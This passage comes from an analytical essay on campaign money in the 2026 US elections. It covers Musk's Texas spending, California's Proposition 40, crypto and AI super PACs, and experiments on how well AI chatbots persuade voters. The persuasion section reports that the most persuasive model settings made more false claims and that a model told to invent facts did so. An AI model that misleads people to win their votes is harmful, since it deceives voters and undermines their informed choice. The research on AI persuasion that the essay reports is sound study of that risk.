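Most of Talarico's fundraising advantage came too early for Musk to have caused it. In February Talarico raised over $2.5 million in 24 hours, a record for his campaign at the time, after CBS declined to broadcast his interview with the comedian Stephen Colbert. Between July and September he raised $64 million to Paxton's $18 million. The public learned about Musk's two largest gifts only in mid-October. Musk's earlier spending may have encouraged some donors, but Talarico led in fundraising before Musk entered the race.

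Comparing Talarico's daily donations before and after Musk's gifts became public would give a better answer. If Talarico's donations jumped in the following days and Hinojosa's didn't, this would be good evidence that naming the donor brought in money. Musk's gifts would then have helped fund the campaign against his own candidate by leading other people to give to Talarico.

### Do politicians keep away from unpopular donors?

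Paxton accepted the benefit of Musk's money, but Mesa found that he did not talk about Musk in the last weeks of the campaign, even though Musk had formally endorsed him in October. Paxton lost nothing by staying silent, because he could benefit from the advertisements without thanking Musk in public.

Candidates are more willing to refuse help when refusing it does them little harm. Politicians as different as Trump and Elizabeth Warren have rejected support from groups with hidden donors during primaries, then accepted it, or planned to, in the general election. Primary voters can punish a candidate for taking the money by choosing someone else from the same party, but in a general election they would have to help the other party.

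If fear of being associated with a donor limited the donor's influence, politicians would turn down large sums in close races or avoid doing the donor favours after winning. There is little sign that they turn down the money. Avoiding favours would be harder to see, but the winners of 2024 gave Musk a powerful job.

Musk's most serious loss may come from the politicians he opposed. Democrats have promised to investigate his ties to Trump and his businesses when they take control of Congress in January. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk's $445 million political gamble backfires as Democrats win big* (2026) points out that the money he spent is a pittance to him, but his companies' billions of dollars in federal business are not. Losing one large contract could cost him more than all his donations. Companies that depend on government may therefore avoid openly backing one party, even if voters don't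 care who funds a campaign.

### How donors avoid exposure

A donor who fears any of these reactions can try to keep their spending private. Campaigns seem to think many donors care about privacy. *Disclosing Disclosure* describes a planned experiment to test whether people give less when reminded that their donations are public. It never took place, because candidates for Congress in 2012 were afraid to give potential donors that reminder.

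The simplest way to avoid attention is to give late. Super PACs must report their spending quickly near an election, but the last reports before the 2026 vote listed only donors who had given by October 14. Musk gave America PAC another $37.8 million in the final weeks, and the public found out in December. According to Cameron, CNBC counted 22 super PACs that formed in the last ten weeks of the campaign and spent about $637 million. If their donors also gave after October 14, voters couldn't learn who they were until after the election.

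Even earlier gifts can stay hidden for weeks. On September 9 Musk gave $75 million to the Senate Leadership Fund, which moved almost the same amount to a new group called Texas PAC the next day. It did the same with his $83 million gift two weeks later. Texans saw the advertisements throughout September and early October, but Birenbaum and Serrano (2026), in *Elon Musk gave $158 million to Senate GOP group helping Paxton*, could identify him as the source only when filings came out on October 15. Talarico's advertisement followed a week later, after early voting had begun. If exposure hurts a candidate, the delay protected Paxton for most of the campaign.

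Donors can also give through other organisations. Cameron reports that FEC records showed only about $110 million in Musk's own name by mid-October, a quarter of his total. The rest went through entities such as his trust and a nonprofit called United States of America Inc. Reporters connected these to Musk fairly easily, and he constantly posted his views on the election on X, the social network he owns. Someone less famous could use the same methods and go unnoticed.

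Donors can hide their identities better by using a shell company. If a donor gives money to a limited liability company that passes it on to a super PAC, the super PAC has to name only the company. *Learning from Campaign Finance Information* describes a case in which foreign money reached US campaigns this way, and puts anonymous spending since *Citizens United* at $1 billion or more.

Some nonprofits can spend on elections without naming their donors. *Disclosure's Last Stand?* gives the example of JCN, a conservative group that campaigns over the choice of judges. Its tax filing for 2015–16 showed only three donations. One of them, $23.4 million from another group, made up 96.6% of its revenue, but the public couldn't see who the donor was.

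A neutral name also helps. Campaign groups often choose names that suggest a movement of ordinary citizens, such as "Californians Against Higher Taxes". *Reading the Fine Print* argues that they do this to make less popular interests more credible. This fits the experiments, in which an unknown group's name did not weaken its attack.

Voters seem to punish donors very little for staying anonymous. Telling people that USA Forward kept its donors secret did not make its advertisement less effective, and the 390 people who chose between candidates for governor did not penalise a candidate whose largest donor was anonymous. Dowling and colleagues also cite a count from the 2014 state elections, in which nonprofits that hid their donors got the result they wanted in 63% of the races they spent on, compared with just under half for outside groups in general. The nonprofits may have chosen easier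 races, so this doesn't prove that secrecy won votes.

A donor can stay hidden from voters without losing influence by privately telling the candidate who paid. Campaign Legal Center's *Stopping Secret Spending* recommends that outside groups name their top three donors in their advertisements. Such a rule would have shown Texans Musk's name in September if it had required Texas PAC to trace its money back past the Senate Leadership Fund.

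## When does concentrated money win?

On the day Musk's candidate lost the Texas Senate race, California voters rejected Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth, by 52.8% to 47.2%. A group of billionaires had paid to defeat it. *Silicon Valley’s richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one* (Hong, 2026) reports that opponents raised $378.4 million, including money for two rival measures, while supporters raised $33.5 million.

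The Californians succeeded where Musk failed, but they only wanted voters to keep the existing law, and their opponents had little money to respond. Publicity can't explain the difference, because anyone who followed either campaign knew that very rich people were paying for it.

### Why did California's billionaire tax fail?

The tax would have applied to people who lived in California on January 1, 2026 and were worth more than $1 billion. There were roughly 200 of them, according to ABC News' *California's Prop 40 'billionaires' tax' measure is rejected, AP projects* (2026). A health workers' union proposed the tax to make up for federal cuts to health funding and expected it to raise about $100 billion. A paper from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, estimated that it would raise about $30 billion, according to Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire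 tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026).

The $378.4 million spent on the campaign is small compared with either figure. Even if the tax would have raised only $30 billion, the campaign was worth its cost to the billionaires as a group if it increased the chance of defeating the tax by 1.3 percentage points.

Free-riding could still have kept spending low, since every billionaire would gain from the tax's defeat even if others paid for it. But Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, had enough at stake to pay for much of the campaign himself. He gave about $102 million to Building a Better California, a committee he founded in January 2026. Fortune estimated that he would owe $13 billion if the tax passed. On that estimate, his gift made financial sense if it raised the chance of defeat by about 0.8 percentage points. He had started moving out of California before the cut-off date, so he might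 have avoided the tax anyway.

Different sources give very different totals for the two sides. Building a Better California raised $333.1 million, and the $378.4 million includes other groups. A California Secretary of State (2026) page showed that supporters had raised $31.4 million by August 2 and opponents $11.3 million. The page listed only committees formed specifically for or against Proposition 40, so it left out Brin's group. A voter who checked it in August would have thought the tax's supporters had far more money.

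Polls suggest the tax was popular until the last two months. PPIC's *Becerra, Hilton Lead Governor’s Race; Majority Back Billionaire Wealth Tax* (2026), from a California research institute, found 54% of likely voters in favour in May. The institute's next poll on the tax, in early September, had it ahead by 52% to 46%, but by mid-October the figures had reversed, according to Main Street Independent's *PPIC poll shows 52% of likely voters opposing Proposition 40* (2026). A University of California, Berkeley poll in October still had the tax ahead by 45% to 43%, but it covered all registered voters, 12% of whom were undecided.

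By late September, opponents had spent more than five times as much as supporters, as Bramwell reports in *Billionaires Outspend Prop. 40 Backers 5-to-1 as California Wealth Tax Support Slips* (2026). Support for the tax fell about six points between the September poll and the election, or about 650,000 of 11 million votes. At $365 per vote, the highest price that Sides and colleagues estimated for television ads, the opponents' $345 million advantage would buy about 945,000 votes. The actual price may have been higher, because television has become more expensive and some of the money went to the rival measures. Still, the opponents probably had enough money to cause the whole shift.

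That doesn't prove that the money caused it. Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, also opposed the tax, arguing that it would drive rich people and their businesses out of the state. The state Democratic Party supported it, but San Francisco's Democrats voted 17–4 against it.

An earlier measure, Proposition 30 in 2022, suggests that Newsom's opposition matters. It would have raised taxes on Californians' incomes above $2 million, mainly to help people buy electric cars. The ride-sharing company Lyft gave at least $45 million to support it, according to Fox Business' *California voters reject a tax-the-rich ballot measure in midterm elections* (2022). The state was going to require most Lyft drivers to use electric vehicles, and Newsom called the measure a scheme to make taxpayers cover the cost. Support fell in the polls after he made an advertisement against it, according to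 the local news site Lookout, and the measure lost.

But Newsom was already against the billionaire tax by June, and it was still ahead in September, so his opposition alone can't explain the fall. It may have mattered more once the opponents could pay to publicize it, in which case the money and his opposition made each other more effective.

*California's election featured a big showdown over taxes* (Walters, 2026) offers another explanation, that Californians have a long record of rejecting tax increases. This might explain why support was weak enough to collapse, but not why it collapsed in the autumn, when most of the advertising appeared.

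The billionaires could also threaten to leave, which cost them much less than a campaign. The Hoover paper estimated that nearly 30% of the wealth the tax was meant to reach had already left California. Newsom's main argument against the tax was about people leaving, so billionaires who gave nothing to the campaign may have influenced the result because they could move. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, instead committed to stay for eight years in return for non-voting Meta shares, which he could sell to pay the tax without losing control of the company.

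### A second measure as insurance

Brin's group also backed two measures, Propositions 41 and 42, that were designed to conflict with the tax, Proposition 40. If either got more "yes" votes than Proposition 40, courts could block the tax even if most voters had approved it. In a September poll, likely voters supported the tax and both measures that could block it, according to LAist's *California billionaires tax has slim lead in new poll* (2026).

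This gave the opponents a second way to win. Proposition 40 needed about 5.47 million votes for a majority. Proposition 42 had 5.61 million "yes" votes in the count published on November 9, so the tax could have passed narrowly and still not taken effect.

Proposition 42 also protects the billionaires in future by adding a ban on new taxes on financial assets to the state constitution. It passed with just over 51% of the vote, according to The Jerusalem Post's *California voters pass ban on new personal property taxes*. The union plans to try again in 2028, but Californians would first have to amend the constitution again.

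Billionaires supplied most of the $159 million behind Proposition 42, as Yu, Hwang and Kuang report in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (2026). But the campaign's mailers and online ads presented the measure as a way to protect pensions and retirement accounts. Newsom and unions representing firefighters and police officers endorsed it. Ordinary voters with savings had a reason to vote for it, whatever they thought of billionaires. It would be harder to argue that defeating a tax on 200 people would protect those savings.

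### Is it easier to block a ballot measure than to pass one?

Political scientists used to think that spending could defeat ballot measures but not pass them. Elisabeth Gerber argued in *The Populist Paradox* (1999) that business groups found it hard to pass new laws by ballot measure, even with heavy spending, and did better at blocking measures they disliked. The California tobacco campaign of 1980 and Propositions 30 and 40 fit this view.

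The selection problem could produce the same pattern even if money worked equally well for both sides. Suppose one measure starts with 60% support, and its backers hardly campaign because they expect to win. Another starts with 44%, and its backers spend $20 million and lift it to 48%. The first measure passes and the second fails, so in a simple comparison the $20 million appears to have had no effect, even though it raised support by four points.

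De Figueiredo, Ji and Kousser (2011), in *Financing Direct Democracy*, tried to correct for this using California measures from 1976 to 2004. Using instrumental variables, they found that spending for a measure substantially raised its chance of passing and that spending against it substantially lowered that chance. They reached the same conclusion for some of the measures when they used early polls to account for initial popularity. Stratmann had also found, in *Is Spending More Potent For or Against a Proposition?* (2006), that supporters' spending was about as effective as opponents'.

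The best evidence comes from a 2008 field experiment by Todd Rogers and Joel Middleton that involved about 18% of Oregon's households. A political committee mailed its recommendations on several initiatives to voters in randomly chosen precincts. The mail won votes for the initiatives the committee supported and against those it opposed, by changing how people voted rather than whether they voted. Rogers and Middleton estimated that two initiatives would have passed without the campaign against them. A similar mailing for a candidate in a general election would probably have done very little.

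If a dollar works about equally well for either side, opponents of a measure have no special advantage once the campaign begins, but they may win more often because they have more money. A tax on billionaires takes a huge sum from each of 200 people and gives a small benefit to each of millions. The 200 can afford to fund a campaign and have a reason to, while few of the millions would give much. Proposition 40's opponents outspent its supporters 11 to one, so they could have won even if their advertisements were less persuasive.

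In Congress, a bill is easier to block than to pass. A ballot measure, by contrast, goes straight to the voters, so donors who want to block one have to win a majority. Those who want to pass one can skip the legislature, as the donors behind Proposition 42 did.

### How can a donor threaten hundreds of legislators at once?

Ballot measures let donors buy a policy directly, but companies that want something from Congress have to influence people who will be in office for years. The cryptocurrency industry found a way to do this that other industries have copied. Its main super PAC, Fairshake, raised a very large fund for the 2024 elections. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) describes the method as using such a fund to punish candidates who support rules the industry dislikes and to reward allies or possible allies in both parties.

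The cryptocurrency super PAC Fairshake and its affiliates spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections. They spent about $10 million attacking Katie Porter, a critic of the industry who was running in California's Senate primary, and she came third. They also spent about $40 million in Ohio to defeat Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who chaired the Senate's banking committee, and he lost. Their advertisements attacked opponents or praised allies on whatever subject seemed likely to win votes, and hardly mentioned cryptocurrency, which few voters cared about.

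Fairshake also meant its money to influence the hundreds of legislators it did not attack. Suppose an industry has $100 million and each attack costs $10 million, so it can afford ten. If 100 legislators support a bill the industry opposes, each faces a one-in-ten chance of an attack. If only ten support it, the industry can attack them all. Legislators would therefore be fairly safe if they acted together, but the industry can easily punish the first few who support the bill.

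Now suppose that an attack lowers a legislator's chance of re-election by five percentage points. With 100 supporters, backing the bill lowers that chance by only half a point on average. That may be enough to deter a legislator if the subject is obscure, because supporting the bill wins almost no votes. But if the bill is popular and supporting it raises the chance of re-election by one point, a sensible legislator will support it despite the threat. The method should therefore work best on issues that voters ignore.

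Fairshake's strategy resembles Chamon and Kaplan's theory of influence through threats, except that Fairshake carried out a few of its threats, which made the rest more believable.

The attacks may deter legislators even if they don't change the election result. Legislators who see a critic of the industry lose after a $10 million attack can't easily tell whether the attack was responsible. An industry could exploit this by attacking critics who are likely to lose anyway. Brown, a Democrat, lost by less than four points in a state that Trump won by 11. The crypto money may have made the difference, or he might have lost without it, but his former colleagues had a reason to be careful in either case.

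In July 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, the first major US law on cryptocurrency. It set rules for stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep the same value as a currency such as the dollar, and most of the industry wanted it. In total, 102 Democrats in the House and 18 in the Senate voted for the act, which is consistent with Fairshake's method having worked. But Trump also supported the act and Republicans controlled both chambers, so some version might have passed without Fairshake.

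The votes of individual Democrats might show how much the threat mattered. If those in competitive seats became friendlier to crypto after 2024 while colleagues in safe seats who had been just as critical did not, fear of an attack would be a likely reason. But Fairshake also intervened in primaries, so even a legislator in a safe seat could have felt threatened.

### What happened when AI donors tried it?

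Two networks of AI super PACs took up the method for the 2026 elections. One of them, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 and advocates light regulation of AI and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave the network $25 million. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors.

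Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. In February 2026, the company gave $20 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, on condition that the money not be spent on elections. The nonprofit doesn't disclose its donors, but Anthropic announced its gift.

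The two sides agree more than their advertisements suggest. Both support some rules, including protections for children online, according to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. They disagree most about whether a federal standard should replace state laws.

Press reports give very different figures for what the networks raised and spent. In April, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million. In June, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) put the sum raised at more than $75 million. Sledge counted spending on races from Federal Election Commission records, and The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) added a figure for the general election.

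| Figure | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Over $140 million | Sum that Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised by April | Axios |
| Over $75 million | Sum that Leading the Future had raised by June | Michigan Public |
| $50.7 million | Both networks' spending on congressional primaries | Sledge |
| $8.5 million | Both networks' spending on the general election by late October | The Intercept |
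| $79 million | All AI super PACs' spending on House and Senate races | Stan |

The first two figures are hard to reconcile. The higher one comes from the network's own announcement, which covers affiliated groups and may include money that donors had promised but not yet paid. The spending figures are easier to reconcile. The two networks had spent $59.2 million by late October, and the remaining $20 million or so of the $79 million total probably came from the last days of the campaign and from AI super PACs outside the two networks. The $79 million total is the best figure for the money that reached congressional races.

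This is small compared with Musk's donations or the spending against Proposition 40. It is also less than Fairshake and its affiliates spent in 2024.

### The fight over Alex Bores

More than a third of the networks' primary spending went to one race, the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-authored the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety, and Leading the Future wanted to make an example of him. It spent more than $8.1 million against him, while Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Sledge's count from federal records puts the two sides' total slightly lower, at $21.3 million.

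Bores came second. Nearly twice as much outside AI money had supported him as opposed him, so his loss doesn't show that the side with more money wins. It also isn't clear that the attacks beat him, because there were plenty of reasons unrelated to AI to prefer the winner, Micah Lasher, who was also a state legislator.

The race matters to Leading the Future mainly for what other legislators learned from it. Some may have noticed that a prominent supporter of AI regulation faced an $8 million attack and lost. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the network had defeated one critic without gaining an ally. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes one of the network's opponents, who pointed out that the network didn't celebrate the result.

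Public First's reply also weakened the threat, because a legislator is less afraid of an $8 million attack if another group will spend $15 million in response. Crypto's critics in 2024 had no comparable group to protect them. The attack also made Bores better known, which can help a candidate for Congress whom few voters had heard of.

Other candidates made AI money a campaign issue. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, won a race for the state Senate after publicly criticising AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money. The White House had pressed him to drop a bill that would make AI companies disclose more about their models. He kept speaking out about AI safety and said after his win that he would continue to work on it.

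Leading the Future did better where it avoided talking about AI. Its Republican arm, American Mission, spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, who was running in a Republican primary for a House seat in Texas. That was less than a twentieth of what the attack on Bores cost. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the advertisement called Gober a "Trump conservative" and a fighter, and didn't explicitly mention AI. Gober won the nomination. The advertisement may have made little difference, but the conditions favored it. Primary voters couldn't choose by party, many probably knew little about the candidates, and nobody had given them a reason to connect Gober with the AI industry.

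### Why did the AI networks retreat to safe seats?

After the primaries, the networks became much more cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in seats that its candidates were almost certain to win.

Campaign experts told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become, especially because of data centres and the threat to jobs. An attack that seems to come from the AI industry might help its target, as the attacks on Talarico may have helped him. On election day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

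Money can't change who wins a safe seat, so a donor who pays for advertising for a candidate with no serious opponent is mostly buying goodwill. Sledge suggested in an interview that the aim may be to have a few friends in Congress who can stop regulation. This is closer to the way companies give to incumbents than to an attempt to win an election. A donor who wants to prevent a law needs only a few grateful legislators on the right committees.

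But Leading the Future wants Congress to pass a federal law that overrides state laws. That takes majorities in both chambers, and in practice usually 60 votes in the Senate. A few allies in safe seats can block a strict federal law, but they can't stop New York or California from passing their own.

Among close general elections, the network spent the most on the Senate race in South Carolina, where two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, but her loss is not clear evidence of a strong reaction against AI money, because Republicans also lost across the country in races where AI money played no part. Most of the Republicans whom Public First's side supported in close races lost too, which would be odd if voters were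 punishing candidates for opposing AI regulation.

In October, even before these results, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Did the money change policy?

These donors wanted to win seats only to influence policy, so their success depends on what governments do. The crypto industry has done much better by that measure so far, getting a federal law within nine months of the 2024 election.

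In July 2025, before Leading the Future existed, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a provision from a budget bill that would have discouraged states from regulating AI. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the super PACs as the industry's response to this defeat. The threat of attacks doesn't seem to have stopped the states. Leading the Future named Bores as a target in November 2025, and a month later New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed his RAISE Act, though only after negotiating changes that weakened it. The network was still campaigning for a national rulebook a year after that.

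It's too early to say that the AI money failed. The Congress elected in November 2026 doesn't meet until January 2027, and much of the influence donors buy is hard to see. If the money works, the first sign may be a strict bill that never comes to a vote, or a small change to a clause about which state laws survive. Leading the Future also ended the campaign with just over $20 million, which it can use to threaten legislators before 2028.

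### Which conditions matter most?

The successful campaigns tended to face little opposing money. Proposition 40's supporters had less than a tenth as much money as their opponents, and no group stepped in to defend crypto's critics. By contrast, Musk in Texas and both sides in the Bores race faced opponents who could afford to respond.

Defending the status quo also helps. Proposition 40's opponents only had to make voters doubt a new tax, while Lyft had to persuade them to accept one. Proposition 42 is a partial exception, since it added to the constitution. But it promised to protect savings from taxes that didn't yet exist, so voting "yes" may have felt like the cautious choice.

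Money helps candidates more when voters don't know them. This condition has the best evidence, including Sides and colleagues' study of advertising in races for different offices. Gober's primary fits the pattern, although one cheap victory is weak evidence.

Low public attention also helps donors, as it does with lobbying. But Proposition 40 shows that donors can also win on a well-known issue if they have popular allies, such as a governor, and far more money than the other side. Attention seems to matter more when a donor needs a politician's help, because the politician will have to defend that help at the next election.

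These conditions often occur together, so it is hard to tell how much each one matters. An obscure issue usually has few organised opponents, and a little-known candidate often runs in a race that few people follow. The cases here are also among the most famous, and many small campaigns may have won or lost without anyone outside the district noticing.

The crypto industry had most of these advantages in 2024. Few voters had strong views about stablecoins, Fairshake could advertise about other subjects, and nobody spent much to oppose it. Leading the Future copied Fairshake's method for AI, but voters discuss AI often, the group has a well-funded rival, and its goal requires Congress to act.

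## Can AI make each dollar of campaigning more persuasive?

Donors in these campaigns mostly paid for television, mail and canvassing, which win few votes per dollar. AI could increase the number of votes won per dollar by making messages cheaper to produce or more persuasive. A chatbot might do both, because it can hold a separate conversation with each voter, as a canvasser does, for a few cents, although the campaign still has to get voters to talk to it.

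### How persuasive is a chatbot?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far, in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that argued for one side, and then rated their agreement again. The chats covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. A typical conversation moved people about nine points towards the model's side, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

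The table shows what made the models more persuasive.

| Change | Extra persuasion |
|---|---|
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 points |
| Using a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies (freely available models) | 2.3 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
| Training the model with ten times as much computing power | 1.6 points |
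| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 points |

Tailoring arguments to each voter's weaknesses, which many people worry AI will do, helped least. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found that customised messages were not clearly better than a generic one. Unlike Hackenburg's team, they found no clear benefit from interaction.

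Picking the best reply made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a much larger one from OpenAI. A campaign can therefore get most of the benefit without the most expensive AI.

The persuasive models made many factual claims, and 81% of them were accurate overall. But the methods that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. When one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims probably weren't what persuaded people, since a model told to invent facts made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

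In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for candidates in real elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of video advertisements tested in earlier US elections. A chatbot supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada (about 1,500 participants) and Poland (about 2,100), chatbots moved opposing voters by around ten points.

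The smaller American effect fits the evidence that persuasion is hardest when voters already know the candidates well. The effect overstates how many votes would change, since someone who moves from 20 to 24 on the scale will still vote the same way. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in a real campaign could be different.

### Have newer experiments confirmed this?

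AI has become more persuasive since it was first compared with campaign advertisements. In two experiments with 10,417 people, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found that chatbots were about as persuasive as videos made by people. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, reported that newer models did better. Chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition at state colleges by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video.

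In the 2026 experiments, however, telling a model to use facts made the models from Anthropic and xAI more persuasive but made OpenAI's much less persuasive. A campaign would have to test its own chatbot, because a method that works on one model may fail on another.

Chatbots can also be more persuasive than skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and 19 professional canvassers. The debaters moved people's attitudes by 8.3 points. The AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than the canvassers did.

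The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Most voters probably won't read 300-word text messages, and Convos, which runs campaign chatbots, instructs its chatbots to open with a sentence and a question. A chatbot that sends short texts may lose most of its advantage over a skilled volunteer, although it will still be much cheaper.

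Changing what people think is also different from getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions after talking to a chatbot. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the chatbot that changed the most opinions weren't the ones that won the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. Canvassers also find it easier to get supporters to vote than to change opponents' minds. Signing a petition at the end of a paid survey takes much less effort than voting, though, so the effect on turnout could be far smaller.

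### How many voters will talk to a chatbot?

People in these experiments had agreed to take part and were being paid. A campaign has to interrupt voters who are doing something else, and nearly all of them ignore it. The table shows how many conversations three attempts produced. The examples come, in order, from Chen and colleagues' 2025 study, Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), and Javaid's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026).

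| Invitation | Sent to | Conversations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram advertisements offering $1 to chat | 8,253 people | 73 | 0.9% |
| Texts before Wisconsin's April 2026 Supreme Court election | 1.1 million people | Just over 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Texts sent in 2026 by the company Vector Political | 2.5 million texts | 20,000–30,000 | 0.8–1.2% |

The rates are very similar but don't measure quite the same thing. The first row counts only people who wrote at least two messages. Vector Political also says that 5–10% of people send some reply to its texts, so its rate depends on what it counts as a conversation.

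The Wisconsin campaign shows how much a low response rate matters. A group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used a Convos chatbot to text voters it had identified as undecided. If the 10,000 conversations were as effective as those in the 2025 experiments, which raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately afterwards, the chatbot would have persuaded about 1,300 people. More than two million people had voted in the state's court election the previous year. Taylor won easily, but we can't tell whether the texts worked because nobody compared the voters who got them with a random group who didn't.

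*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that researchers have focused too much on how persuasive a message is and too little on how many people it reaches. If 1% of people respond to a chatbot, raising that to 2% would win as many votes as doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness.

### What does it cost to persuade one voter?

Chen and colleagues' 2025 study is unusual because it includes the cost of finding people to talk to. The researchers spent $199.74 on advertisements inviting Facebook and Instagram users to chat, and got 55 conversations. That is $3.63 each, plus about five cents to run the AI. In their experiment on immigrants' college costs, support was still five percentage points higher five weeks after the conversation. The cost of persuading one person is therefore

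$3.68 ÷ 0.05 ≈ $74

The table compares this with their other estimates.

| Method | Cost of one conversation or view | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, through ordinary advertisements | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, through advertisements offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, with paid survey participants | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
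| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

This makes the chatbots look cheaper, but the result depends heavily on the assumption that the YouTube advertisement would keep only 1% of its effect outside a survey, while the chatbots would keep all of theirs. The researchers had asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey would survive in real life, and 1% was the lowest answer. The median was 14%.

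If the median expert was right, persuading someone through YouTube costs about $7, far less than through a chatbot. That seems too low, given that Sides and colleagues estimated at least $125 per vote for television in major statewide races. But if advertisements lose 99% of their effect outside a survey, chatbots probably lose some of theirs too. If persuading someone through YouTube costs $100, a chatbot that finds people through ordinary advertisements is cheaper only if it keeps at least 74% of its effect. It may keep more than a video does, since people who type replies are paying attention. However, the researchers noticed that people who came from Facebook and Instagram engaged less than the survey participants did.

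These figures measure the cost of changing someone's mind about a policy, which is easier than getting a voter to abandon their party. A campaign for a ballot measure could use them as a rough guide, but a candidate for the Senate should expect to pay more for each vote.

Most people don't want to talk to a political chatbot, which would also limit how many people a campaign could persuade this way. The researchers estimate that if half of all American adults saw the advertisement offering $1, it would produce 1.1 million conversations and persuade about 57,000 people. At the prices they paid, that would cost only about $4 million, but a donor with $400 million couldn't persuade 100 times as many people.

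### Which cost has AI lowered?

AI has made messages much cheaper to produce. In the debater experiments, a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, or about £7 at the debaters' basic pay of £30 an hour. A chatbot can do the same job for a few cents. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* that ordinary AI-written campaign messages were already as persuasive as those written by people, and that larger models brought smaller and smaller improvements.

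Getting people's attention costs as much as before. In the $3.68 conversation, the AI accounted for five cents, or just over 1%, and nearly all the rest went on advertisements. If the AI had been free, the cost of persuading one person would have fallen from $74 to $73.

More persuasive models save more money. The newer models' immediate effect was about 50% larger than that of the models behind the $74 estimate. If it faded at the same rate, the cost would fall to a little under $50. That saving is useful, but too small to let a campaign buy an election it would otherwise lose badly.

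AI could even make it more expensive to get voters' attention. When messages cost almost nothing to write, campaigns send more of them, and voters stop reading them. Jessica Alter, whose group Tech for Campaigns helps Democrats with digital marketing, told Javaid that political texting worked until campaigns overused it. She doubts that AI can "rescue channels that people already hate".

### How long does the effect last?

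About 40% of AI's persuasive effect seems to remain after a month. The share was between 36% and 42% in the 2025 experiments with British adults. The effect on support for immigrants' college costs fell from about 13 points to 5 over five weeks, and the effect of a video made by a person faded just as fast.

Researchers contacted the people in the debater study again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to almost nothing. The AI's effect was still larger, but by only 1.5 points.

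The cost of persuading a voter depends heavily on how quickly the effect fades. A $3.68 conversation that raises support by 13 points costs $28 per person persuaded if the vote is the same day, but about $190 if the vote is ten months later and only 15% of the effect is left. Campaigns should therefore wait until just before an election, but that is also when everybody else is advertising and attention costs the most.

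Repeated conversations might prevent the effect from fading, but this would be hard to prove. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) studied political articles and video clips in *Dynamic Persuasion* and concluded that an experiment would need an unrealistic number of people to detect a build-up from repeated exposure.

### What happens when both sides have AI?

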